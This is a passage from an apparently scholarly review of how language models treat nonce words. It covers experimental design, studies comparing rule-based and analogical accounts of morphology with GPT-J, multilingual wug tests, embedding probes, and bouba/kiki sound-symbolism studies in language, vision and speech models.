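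Gupta and colleagues used BERT's embedding of a whole nonce word to predict which senses or body parts the word would bring to mind. They then asked 281 students to choose three of seven nonce words for each sense or body part. The predictions correlated significantly with the students' choices for 6 of the 11 categories, including hearing and sight but not smell or touch. An embedding may therefore match human judgements on some dimensions and not others. Even a good match shows only that the embedding contains the information, and the model may not use it when answering.

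### Order, repeated runs and decoding settings

A model may prefer whichever option comes first, so researchers should present each pair in both orders. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher always lists "tool" before "animal", the model will seem to prefer tools every time. With both orders, its answers split evenly, and comparing the two orders shows that it was choosing by position. Researchers should also start a new conversation for each item, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

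Repeating a question shows how stable a model's answer is. Chen and colleagues ran each item three times under each prompt and counted how often the model gave the same answer every time. This happened on 16% to 60% of items, depending on the model, experiment and prompt. A fair coin would give the same result three times in a row on 25% of items. OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 16% and 32%, which is hard to distinguish from coin-flipping with only 50 items. Chen and colleagues used the majority answer for each item, which produces a definite choice even if the model has hardly any preference.

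Chen and colleagues had tried to limit this variation by setting the *temperature* to 0 where possible. Temperature controls the randomness in picking each token, and at 0 the program should always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Commercial services can still return different answers at this setting. More surprisingly, Minerva gave the same answer in every run on only 49% to 58% of items, although it ran locally with greedy decoding, which should produce identical answers to identical prompts. They don't explain this. Invalid replies may account for some of it, and so might a preference for the left or right option if the options changed sides between runs.

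Temperature 0 also hides how strong a preference is. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, greedy decoding picks the first every time, just as it would if the probability were 0.99. Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by reading the probabilities directly or by sampling many answers at temperature 1. With 30 samples and a true preference of 60%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so detecting small preferences requires more samples or more items.

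### Contamination

Nonce words stop being new once they become well known, as "wug" has. Carroll's "Jabberwocky" is out of copyright and widely reproduced online, and in *Through the Looking-Glass* Humpty Dumpty explains several of its words. Large training sets almost certainly contain both the poem and his explanations, so a model that defines "slithy" correctly may just be repeating his definition.

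Putting new nonce words into a well-known test only partly solves the problem of prior exposure. "This is a drasket. Now there are two of them" is still recognisable as Berko's test, and a model may have learned from discussions of the test what answer people expect. Researchers can reduce this risk by also using ordinary sentences that require the plural.

Published items can end up in later training data, so it is better to publish the generator and make new items for each study. DERELAB works this way. In its tests of eight models on two kinds of task, accuracy varied little across 20 sets of problems generated from different random seeds, with a standard deviation below 8% of the mean in every case. Using new words therefore need not make results hard to compare. Researchers should also turn off web search, since an assistant may use it to find the paper an item came from.

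### A worked item set

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant, given no context, tends to take an unfamiliar English noun for a tool or an animal. "Drasket" would be a poor item because it rhymes with "basket", "casket" and "gasket", which are all objects, so its form favours "tool". It would be fine for a test of plurals.

1. Choose 60 names of tools and 60 names of animals, all with two syllables and six to eight letters, and similar in frequency. Use each as a template in Wuggy to generate ten candidates, 1,200 in all.
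2. Remove candidates within one edit of a word in English or another major language, and those that sound like a real word or contain a recognisable stem or ending. Search for the rest, including their plurals, in a large text collection and on the web, and keep only those with no matches.
3. Run the remaining candidates through the tokeniser of each model, in the exact prompt. Keep those that split into three tokens, and remove any with a token that suggests a tool or an animal.
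4. Ask a few people to name any real word that each candidate brings to mind, and drop candidates for which several people give the same word. Then pick 20 items from tool templates and 20 from animal templates at random. If the two groups get different answers, traces of the templates have probably survived.
5. Add 20 real nouns, half of them tools and half animals, to check that the model understands the task. Give the same questions to a group of people for comparison.
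6. Ask about each nonce word in both orders and two wordings, 25 times each at temperature 1, which makes 4,000 responses. Run a separate version that also offers "I don't know", and report invalid replies in both.

The analysis should average the responses for each word and then compare the 40 averages, because 100 answers about one word are not 100 independent pieces of evidence about unfamiliar nouns. If the share of "tool" answers has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across words, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share extends about 9 points either side. An overall share of 55% would then be compatible with no preference, despite the 4,000 responses. Increasing the number of words to 160 would halve the interval, while collecting more responses per word would barely narrow it.

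## Inflecting and deriving nonce words: rules or analogy

In a *wug test*, a person or language model is given a nonce word and has to produce an inflected or derived form of it. Inflection produces another form of the same word, such as "wugs" from "wug", while derivation produces a new word, such as "availability" from "available". Linguists have long argued about whether people produce forms like "wugs" by rule or by analogy with words they know, and some now ask the same question about language models.

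A rule consists of a condition and a change, such as "if the noun ends in a hissing or buzzing sound, add '-es'". Once a speaker has learned the rule, it applies to every word that meets the condition, even one otherwise unlike any word the speaker knows. On the analogical account, speakers remember individual words and compare each new word with them. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, give the example of the nonce verb "spling", whose past tense people often judge to be "splang", although "-ed" is more common in English. An analogical model can explain this by the verb's resemblance to "sing", "ring" and "sink".

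Some theories combine the two accounts. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince proposed that speakers use rules for regular forms and something like analogy for irregular ones. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, argued instead that speakers use many rules with different scores, and no analogy.

The theories also disagree about whether speakers store regular forms like "rotated". Rule-based theories usually assume that speakers don't, because they can always produce "rotated" from "rotate". If so, how often someone has heard "rotated" should make no difference. An analogical model stores regular forms too, so their frequency can matter.

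### The Minimal Generalization Learner

*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) makes the rule-based account testable with a program that learns rules from phonetically spelled pairs such as "miss" and "missed". The program starts with one rule per pair, such as "add 't' after 'miss'". It then compares rules that make the same change and forms a new rule from what their conditions share. For example, "miss" and "press" both end in a similar vowel followed by "s", so they give the rule "add 't' after a vowel of this kind followed by 's'". Repeating this produces a long list of rules, from very narrow to very general.

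The program then scores each rule. A rule's *scope* is the number of training words that meet its condition, and its *hits* are the words for which it gives the right form. Hits divided by scope is the rule's reliability. On that measure, a rule that is right 5 times out of 5 would beat one that is right 990 times out of 1,000, although there is much more evidence for the second. Albright and Hayes therefore lower the score of rules with a small scope:

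p* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z × √(p* × (1 − p*) / scope)

The number z sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1.15, the rule with 5 hits out of 5 gets a confidence of 0.77, and the one with 990 out of 1,000 gets 0.99.

For each possible change to a new word, the program finds the applicable rule with the highest confidence and uses that confidence as the resulting form's score. It can therefore rate "splinged" and "splung" separately, much as people find both possible but prefer one.

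### The Generalized Context Model

The Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed to explain how people sort things into categories, has no rules. It stores every training word and measures the distance *d* between a new word *x* and each stored word *w*, based on the differences between their sounds. It then converts distance into similarity:

similarity(x, w) = exp(−(d(x, w) / s)^p)

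With the common settings p = 1 and s = 0.3, similarity is 1 for identical words, 0.37 at a distance of 0.3, and 0.14 at 0.6. The support for an outcome *c*, such as taking "-ness", is the summed similarity of the stored words with that outcome, as a share of the total:

support(c) = Σ n(w) × similarity(x, w), over words with outcome c / the same sum over all words

In the type-based version of the model, n(w) is 1 for every word. In the token-based version, it is the number of times the word occurs in the training text. "Token" here has its linguistic sense of one occurrence of a word, not a unit in a language model's vocabulary. Because similarity falls quickly with distance, a few very close words can outweigh many distant ones.

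Neither program is clearly the better model of how people inflect nonce words. Albright and Hayes found that their rule learner predicted people's answers better. In *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English* (2014), Rácz, Beckner and colleagues asked 111 Americans to choose between regular and irregular past tenses for 316 nonce verbs. The analogical model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.50, and the rule learner's at 0.39. But the rule learner did better on verbs resembling "drive" and "drove" (0.64 against 0.37), and it added some predictive power overall.

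### Working out a noun for "pepulative"

English has two common endings for turning an adjective into a noun, "-ity" and "-ness". Hofmann and colleagues trained both programs on pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity", then gave them nonce adjectives such as "pepulative", whose noun could be "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness".

The programs' training data included 4,508 nouns in "-ity" and 2,438 in "-ness" formed from adjectives in "-ive". A rule adding "-ity" after any "-ive" would therefore be right about 65% of the time. The rule learner found a narrower rule with higher confidence, which adds "-ity" after "-tive". It chose "pepulativity" whether it counted each distinct word once or every occurrence.

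The analogical model's prediction for "pepulative" depended on how it counted similar words. When it counted each distinct word once, it also predicted "-ity", which most similar words take. For example, adjectives in "-lative" have 88 nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness". When it counted every occurrence, it predicted "pepulativeness". One of the closest words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity".

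An example with made-up distances shows how this happens. Suppose "manipulative" is at a distance of 0.3 from "pepulative", and five other adjectives, which take only "-ity", are each at 0.6. If we count distinct words, "manipulative" adds 0.37 to the sum for each suffix, because both of its nouns exist, and the other five together add 0.68 to the sum for "-ity". The support for "-ity" is 1.05 / 1.41, or 74%. If we count occurrences instead, and the other five nouns occur 100 times each, the sum for "-ness" is 1,544 × 0.37, or about 568, and the sum for "-ity" is about 77. The support for "-ness" is then 88%.

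### Comparing both programs with GPT-J

Hofmann and colleagues wanted to know which program behaves more like GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They chose GPT-J because its training data, the Pile, is public. They could therefore train both programs on words from the Pile, count how often each word occurred there, and check that their nonce adjectives, and both possible nouns for each, never appeared in it.

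Researchers used UniPseudo to make 50 nonce adjectives with each of four endings. In the Pile, real adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity", those in "-ish" always take "-ness", and those in "-ive" and "-ous" take either. For each nonce adjective, the researchers added up GPT-J's log-probabilities for the tokens of the "-ity" noun and of the "-ness" noun, and took the more probable noun as GPT-J's choice. They repeated this with 12 prompts and averaged the results. Because they did not adjust for length, GPT-J's choices may partly reflect how many tokens each noun has.

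The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Nouns in "-ity" / "-ness" in the Pile | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
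| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't be used to decide between rules and analogy, because both programs always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", and so matched GPT-J equally well. A study of regular plurals would have the same problem, however well the model did. On the two variable endings, the programs agreed for only 54% of the adjectives, so GPT-J's choices for the rest can show which program it resembles.

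The analogical model that counted occurrences matched GPT-J best on both variable endings, "-ous" and "-ive", and GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness". This analogical model's lead over the other three models was statistically significant for "-ous", but for "-ive" it was not significantly better than the rule learner that counted occurrences.

Analogy alone does not explain this result. When the programs counted each distinct word once, the rule learner matched GPT-J better than the analogical model did on both variable endings. The analogical model was the closer match only when it also took into account how often each word occurred.

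### Frequency effects in regular words

GPT-J might still use a rule for regular endings and analogy for variable ones, as dual-mechanism theories propose for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words.

The first test was whether GPT-J had retained information about individual nouns. Across 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile 89.5% of the time. It did so for 84.2% of adjectives in "-ive", where the ending alone is a poor guide, so it must have learned something about many individual words.

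They then took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how much more probable GPT-J found that noun than the missing one. This gap was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred up to 10 times. If GPT-J produced regular nouns by rule without storing them, the gap should be the same for rare and frequent nouns. Frequency had this effect for all ten endings with all 12 prompts, even for very regular endings like "-less". The effect was greatest where "-ity" and "-ness" competed most (r² = 0.75).

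Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. I think the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-J stores information about regular nouns as well as irregular ones.

A model could remember "selfishness" and still apply a general rule to a new adjective like "friquish". Hofmann and colleagues mention this possibility, and frequency effects on words the model has seen don't exclude it.

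### Comparison with people

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the nonce adjectives. The analogical model that counted distinct words agreed with the majority choice most often, on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. The researchers infer that people generalise from the number of distinct words that follow a pattern, while language models give too much weight to frequent words.

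The low figures for GPT-4 are weak evidence that it is less human-like than GPT-J. Each adjective received only 11 judgements, and Hofmann and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that people hardly agreed on the variable endings. Agreement was 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another 11 people might well have produced different majorities. With 50 adjectives per ending, 40% is also not reliably different from 50%. The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred, because they could not get its probabilities.

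A separate comparison gives some evidence for the difference between people and GPT-J. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than those without. GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower frequency in the Pile.

### Wug tests in several languages

Earlier wug tests mostly measured whether a model gave the expected form, not how it produced that form. In 2023, Weissweiler and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 English verbs, 174 German nouns, 123 Tamil verbs and 40 Turkish items. They collected answers from native speakers and counted a response as correct if it was among the most common human answers. ChatGPT did worse than both people and the best programs built for the task, especially in English. It was also biased towards real words, more so in languages it had seen more data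 for.

In 2024, Dang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in French, German, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Both models generally produced the right forms, and GPT-4 did slightly better. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues report in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) that the 2024 study found success depended on a language's complexity, particularly on how predictable its inflected forms are.

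Pantelidou and colleagues tested that explanation against an alternative, that models do better in languages with more speakers, which probably have more training text. They made 30 nonce nouns in each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish by changing the first consonant of real nouns, as in "mucumber" and "rospital". Six models and 40 native speakers of each language gave the plurals.

BERT failed almost completely. The other five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) were about as accurate as people overall. Four of them got every Spanish plural right, while people averaged 96%. In English they did better than people, who averaged 85% and sometimes made typing errors or wrote the real word instead.

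The five models were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than its grammatical complexity score, although both had a significant effect. This is only suggestive, because four languages are too few to separate these effects from other differences between them. Some Catalan errors, for example, were failures to adjust the spelling, such as "fronjes" for "fronges". The researchers also had no figures for the models' training data in each language and assumed that the amount increases with the number of speakers.

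The scoring also makes it harder to tell whether a model uses rules or analogy. Pantelidou and colleagues accepted "sunguses" as the plural of "sungus" but marked "sungi" wrong. Yet "sungus" differs from "fungus" by one letter, so analogy with the closest real word would give "sungi". A model could therefore lose points for using analogy, and a high score on the other items would be as compatible with a rule as with analogy.

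### Spanish verbs with an irregular stem

A model can also score higher than people while generalising differently. *Character-aware Transformers*, the 2026 comparison of five small models, used a pattern in Spanish verbs like "poner" (to put). The irregular stem "pong-" appears in "pongo" (I put) and throughout the subjunctive, as in "ponga", but the other present-tense forms have the regular stem, as in "pones" (you put). Neither sound nor meaning obviously explains why "pongo" shares its stem with the subjunctive.

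*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* compares the models with 107 Spanish speakers from an earlier experiment. For each of 15 nonce verbs, the speakers saw two forms and supplied a third. The table shows how often people and models produced the expected stem. The models in the table were trained on a set in which 10% of verbs were irregular, close to the proportion in Spanish.

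| | "I" form, like "pongo" | Subjunctive forms, like "ponga" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three models that ignored the position of grammatical tags | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Two models that encoded the position of tags | 47–50% | 47–50% |

All five models scored higher overall than people, who averaged 33%. But people extended the irregular stem most readily to the "I" form, and none of the models did. Three of the models had apparently learned a simpler pattern, in which only the subjunctive takes the irregular stem.

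The nonce verbs switched between consonants in ways Spanish verbs do not, such as "bus-" and "but-". The models may therefore have had trouble with the unfamiliar consonants rather than the pattern itself. Each model also learned from only 232 verbs, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before an invented vector

While the experiments so far compared answers, Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined the internal workings of three models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the next word and not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university".

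The researchers first trained a simple classifier on the models' token embeddings to separate tokens that follow "a" from tokens that follow "an", using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple". They then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma, so it was using more than spelling. When the researchers removed the one direction in the embedding space that the classifier relied on, a new classifier could no longer do the task reliably.

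Kim and Lee then made nonce words directly as vectors. They sampled 500 vectors, *z*, from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of ordinary tokens. They removed each vector's component along the direction **d** and added back a chosen amount, α:

z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd

All versions of a nonce word made this way are identical except along **d**. The researchers put each version into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and asked each model to translate it into English. As α increased, all three models shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorised an article for these vectors, so the experiment shows that they use this direction to choose between "a" and "an". They preferred "a" at low α more strongly than they preferred "an" at high α, perhaps because "a" is more common in English.

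A model writes the article before the noun, so choosing the right article requires information about the sound that comes next. Kim and Lee could often predict the word after the article from the model's internal state in the later layers, at the point where it chooses the article. The right word was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time. Changing the part of that state corresponding to **d** switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model. They found similar effects of a single direction in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, using other models.

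The same direction had little consistent effect when the models were asked whether a nonce noun begins with a vowel sound. A model can therefore use a regularity without being able to report it, which is a good reason not to rely on direct questions about grammar.

### From analogical behaviour to an analogical mechanism

Kim and Lee describe the models' choice of article as "rule-like", but they say the term describes behaviour and that their experiments can't show whether the models apply a symbolic rule. The same caution applies to Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion about analogy. Of the four programs they compared, the one that matched GPT-J best still disagreed with it on about 30% of the variable adjectives. Another program, perhaps one with better rules, might match GPT-J more closely.

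The two accounts are also less distinct than their names suggest. *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense* treats the rule learner's scores as a measure of "structured" similarity, because the words that support a rule must share a sound pattern as well as form their past tense in the same way. A rule learner that combined many narrow rules, instead of using only the one with the highest confidence, could behave much like an analogical model. Conversely, an analogical model that compared only the first sounds of words would choose "a" or "an" exactly as a rule would. Answers to nonce words can rule out particular programs more easily than they can rule out every version of either account.

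Experiments that change the model or its training data provide stronger evidence. Kim and Lee's results suggest that the choice of article depends on one feature of the next word rather than its overall resemblance to stored words. But English has almost no exceptions to this pattern, so the result may not carry over to "-ity" and "-ness". To test those endings, researchers could remove "manipulativeness" and similar nouns from an open training corpus, retrain the model, and see whether it switches to "pepulativity". A switch would show that those nouns had influenced the answer, but not that the model compares "pepulative" with them when it responds.

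The evidence so far suggests that when a pattern varies, GPT-J's choices for new words depend partly on how often similar words occurred in its training text. This is hard to explain with a single default rule such as "add '-ness'", but it doesn't show how the model computes the answer.

It is also uncertain how far this applies to current models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and none of these experiments included a frontier model released in 2026. Such models can probably form regular plurals, given how well free assistants did in 2025. To find out whether they also give extra weight to frequent words, researchers would need to know what was in their training data, which companies rarely publish. Researchers could instead repeat the experiment on newer models with public training data, such as the Olmo series.

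## What models read into the form of a nonce word

GPT-J could choose between "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness" without assigning any meaning to "pepulative". People, however, find some meaning in nonce words even without context. Experiments on whether language models do the same have given conflicting results.

### Five models on the Italian forced-choice tasks

Chen and colleagues gave five models the two Italian experiments in which people had chosen the option closer in meaning. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answer directly. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. These four learned mostly from English text. The fifth, Minerva, has only seven billion parameters, but its developers trained it from scratch with Italian as a main language.

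The researchers prompted each model in Italian to consider what the pseudoword might mean, then reply with only the chosen item. In a second version, they also told the model that it was a native speaker aged 19 to 34 and should use its intuition. They compared each model's majority answer over three runs with every participant's answer to the same item. The table gives the estimated percentage of agreement, with † marking scores significantly above chance (50%).

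| | Two pseudowords, plain prompt | Two pseudowords, persona | Two real words, plain prompt | Two real words, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 59.7† |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 58.9† | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 58.3† |
| o4-mini | 56.1 | 54.2 | 57.8† | 58.5† |
| Minerva | 58.8† | 54.8 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| fastText | 66.3† | – | 58.1† | – |

When both options were pseudowords, every model scored well below fastText. Only Minerva with the plain prompt scored significantly above chance, and its score was not significantly above chance on the items that all five models answered validly. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, so this is little evidence that any model shared people's preferences.

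With real words as options, the four larger models did about as well as fastText. Only GPT-4o's 59.7% would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten tests, but all eight of the larger models' scores were above 55%. The persona made no significant difference overall.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the familiar words helped. The second experiment is also easier because the model has to interpret one pseudoword instead of two. It might not need to interpret that one, because if people and models both prefer the same real word in a pair, they will agree whatever the pseudoword is. The words in each pair were similar in frequency, length and grammar, which makes some shared preferences unlikely, but one word could still be more vivid or have more uses. Showing the same pairs with different pseudowords would test this.

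People had agreed with fastText more often when the two options differed more in cosine similarity. The researchers then checked whether the models used the same cue, since a model that did should agree with people more on those items. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed a significant effect, and only in the second experiment.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are insensitive to the cue. This is too strong a conclusion for the second experiment, given that each experiment had only 50 items. The estimated effects in that experiment, in log-odds per standard deviation, were 0.27 for fastText, 0.22 for o4-mini and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. The last two were not significant, but they are too close to fastText's figure to show that these models use the cue less than people do. The first experiment supports the conclusion better, since three of its five estimates were slightly negative.

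They also asked whether the reasoning models used more reasoning tokens on items that people found difficult. People were reliably more divided on some items than on others, but the number of reasoning tokens had no consistent relation to how divided they were or to their response times. Three of the 16 correlations were significant, all for o4-mini and none above 0.34.

All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since and may score differently.

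### Emotional tone and the senses in embeddings

A model's embeddings may contain information that does not show up in its answers. In *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, Waal and Cassani (2025) tested whether embeddings could predict the emotional tone of 1,500 English pseudowords, which people had rated from negative to positive. They trained a regression to predict the tone of more than 13,000 real words from their embeddings, then applied it to the pseudowords. They represented each pseudoword as the average of its token vectors before the model had processed them. As a baseline, they ran the same regression on how often each of the 26 letters occurs in each string.

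The table shows the correlations between predicted and human ratings. The second column covers 309 pseudowords at least two edits from any real word. This excludes items like "toutured", which people may rate as if it were "tortured".

| Predictions from | All pseudowords | No close neighbour | Most negative quarter | Most positive quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
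| fastText | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.10–0.19 |

The embeddings of all five language models predicted the ratings moderately well, but so did the letter counts, which don't include letter order. For pseudowords without a close neighbour, the letter counts were clearly better. Llama 3.2 was best at ranking the most negative pseudowords, though its confidence interval overlaps that of the letter counts. The embeddings therefore contain some information about emotional tone, but much of it may reflect which letters the tokens contain.

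Waal and Cassani also put 51 of the pseudowords at the end of 100 sentences, which ranged from very negative to very positive. In multilingual BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the tone of the pseudoword's own vector depended mainly on the sentence. They regard RoBERTa as an exception in which pseudowords keep some of their tone, because negative pseudowords became more positive in positive sentences, and positive ones more negative in negative sentences. However, they measured this change by subtracting the pseudoword's tone in isolation from its tone in the sentence. Negative pseudowords start with a lower tone, so their increase would be larger even if the sentence had completely overwritten it. The pattern therefore does not show that any of the original tone survived.

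The effect of pseudowords on whole sentences is better evidence. In multilingual BERT and GPT-2, ending a positive sentence with a pseudoword that people rate as negative made the representation of the whole sentence slightly more negative. One of the sentence templates was "We were all incredibly happy to celebrate the funny ...", and one of the negative pseudowords was "puyfred". Negative real words had the same effect, but stronger. The results for RoBERTa and Llama 3.2 were less consistent. Waal and Cassani had no human ratings of the sentences for comparison.

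Gupta and colleagues found a similar signal for sensory associations. They trained a small network on ratings of real words to predict these associations from BERT's embeddings. For nonce words, the predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.73 for sensations inside the body and 0.69 for hearing. The other significant correlations, for the torso, sight, taste, and the hands and arms, were between 0.43 and 0.57.

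Correlations for ordinary nonce words would probably be lower, because the researchers generated about 640,000 candidates, filtered them, and mixed the 12 highest-scoring words for each category with low-scoring ones. Some words also have recognisable endings. "Caeduseousness", which had a high score for inner sensations, ends like "nervousness". Students chose nonce words containing "tion" for inner sensations 54% of the time, against 43% by chance. Both the students and BERT may have responded to the form of an abstract noun, much as readers writing definitions may have taken the "s" in a pseudoword for a plural.

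### Asking models about form

Prompted models can judge some aspects of form directly. In August 2024, Vitevitch asked ChatGPT to rate how much 60 one-syllable nonwords sounded like English words, on a scale from 1 to 7. Its ratings correlated at 0.35 with phonotactic probability, a measure of how often a word's sounds and pairs of sounds occur in English, so ChatGPT had learned something about English sound patterns from text. The correlation was higher, about 0.55, for 19 native speakers who had heard the same nonwords. For ratings of how likely one would be to buy a product with that name, the correlation was about 0.5 for both ChatGPT and people.

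Toro (2026), in *ChatGPT Relies More Heavily on Consonants Than on Vowels to Recognize Words*, asked GPT-4o questions such as whether "nateral" or "nalural" was more similar to "natural". GPT-4o chose the option with the original consonants 76% of the time in English and 72% in Spanish. People also rely more on consonants than on vowels when they recognise written words, although Toro did not test people on this task. A model with no information about the letters in its tokens could hardly show such a preference.

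Vitevitch also found that ChatGPT may treat a string as a word of another language. Vitevitch gave ChatGPT 20 Spanish words that mean nothing in English and asked, in English, for a word that sounds like each one. The first three answers were "quota", "banana" and "legal", but nearly all the rest were Spanish. For "pelo" (hair), ChatGPT gave "cielo" (sky). When Vitevitch specifically asked for an English word, it gave "pillow". A researcher who used "pelo" as an English nonce word could therefore mistake a Spanish association for something the model had inferred from the word's form.

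Unlike these tasks, the one that Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) used in *Iconicity in Large Language Models* involved guessing what nonce words might mean. They prompted GPT-4 to act as an expert on the language of a fictional tribe, the Tubar, whose words sound like what they mean. GPT-4 then made up words for 68 meanings, such as "looana" for "movement". The researchers gave 672 Czech and German speakers two words in their own language and two Tubar words, and asked them to match the pairs.

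People were right 66–73% of the time, depending on their language and the language of GPT-4's prompt. Chance is 50%, and in an earlier experiment Czech speakers were right 57–61% of the time with real Turkish, Japanese and Hindi words. GPT-4 was right 75–80% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78–82%. Claude had not invented the words, so success did not depend on a model recognising patterns in its own output.

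Word length was the strongest predictor of the models' success. They did better when the longer Tubar word belonged with the longer Czech or German word. Similarity in sound also helped, but part of the result can be explained without any subtle link between sound and meaning.

### Bouba and kiki in people

People tend to associate certain speech sounds with certain qualities, which is called sound symbolism. The best-known example is the bouba/kiki effect, in which "bouba" seems round to people and "kiki" spiky. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a similar effect with "maluma" and "takete" in the first half of the twentieth century. Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, tested speakers of 25 languages from nine families and found strong evidence for the effect overall.

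The effect is stronger for speakers of some languages than others. *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the figures from that study. English speakers matched each word to the expected shape 88% of the time, while Mandarin speakers did so 52% of the time for "bouba" and 54% for "kiki".

The bouba-kiki effect was no stronger in scripts that write "bouba" with rounder characters and "kiki" with spikier ones, which is evidence against explaining it by the round shapes of "b" and "o" and the angular shape of "k". Fort and Schwartz (2022), in *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma*, link the effect to regularities in how round and spiky objects look and sound. Loconsole and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, found that chicks one and three days old chose a spiky shape when they heard "kiki" and a round one when they heard "bouba". This suggests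 that the association does not depend on language.

A model trained only on text has no access to the sounds of words. It could still learn the association between sound and shape indirectly, either from spelling, if words for round things tend to contain certain letters, or from the many texts that discuss "bouba" and "kiki".

### Bouba and kiki in vision and speech models

In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) tested two versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions and that many later vision-language models use as a component. They gave each version pairs of shapes that differed only in having curved or straight edges, and recorded which label it rated most probable for each shape. Both versions labelled both shapes in a pair correctly about 80% of the time when the labels were synonyms of "curved"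 and "sharp", but were mostly at chance when the labels were pseudowords.

The researchers also put the two shapes side by side in one image and used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to its match with a label. Neither version consistently linked "bouba" to the round shape and "kiki" to the jagged one.

This contradicts a 2023 study by Morris Alper and Hadar Averbuch-Elor, who found strong evidence for the effect in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared the embeddings of pseudowords with those of adjectives and generated images. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this method picks up regularities in the vocabulary of one language. They point out that a replication with Japanese models found no effect, although Japanese speakers had shown the strongest effect among speakers of 25 languages. Japanese words with "p" often describe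 round things, such as "puku-puku" (puffing up), whereas in the bouba/kiki effect "p" goes with spikiness.

Since the effect in people depends on sound, models that process audio should provide a fairer test. In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave four such models 2,930 pseudowords as text, as phonetic symbols and as synthetic speech, and asked them to choose between opposites such as "sharp" and "round" or "big" and "small". On average, the models scored above the baseline on 13 of the 19 scales, including sharp/round. This is only modest evidence, since 19 coin flips would give 13 or more heads about 8% of the time. The answer key also came from average human ratings of classes of sounds, not of the words themselves. In a direct comparison with people, the highest correlation across scales was 0.58.

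Tsai and colleagues had eight models rate human recordings of 536 pseudowords for roundness and pointedness, then compared the results with people's ratings of the same words. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings, out of a maximum of 0.84 given the reliability of those ratings. Three models showed no significant correlation. People's ratings followed spectral tilt, which describes how a sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies, more closely than any other acoustic cue. No model's ratings followed spectral tilt to a comparable degree.

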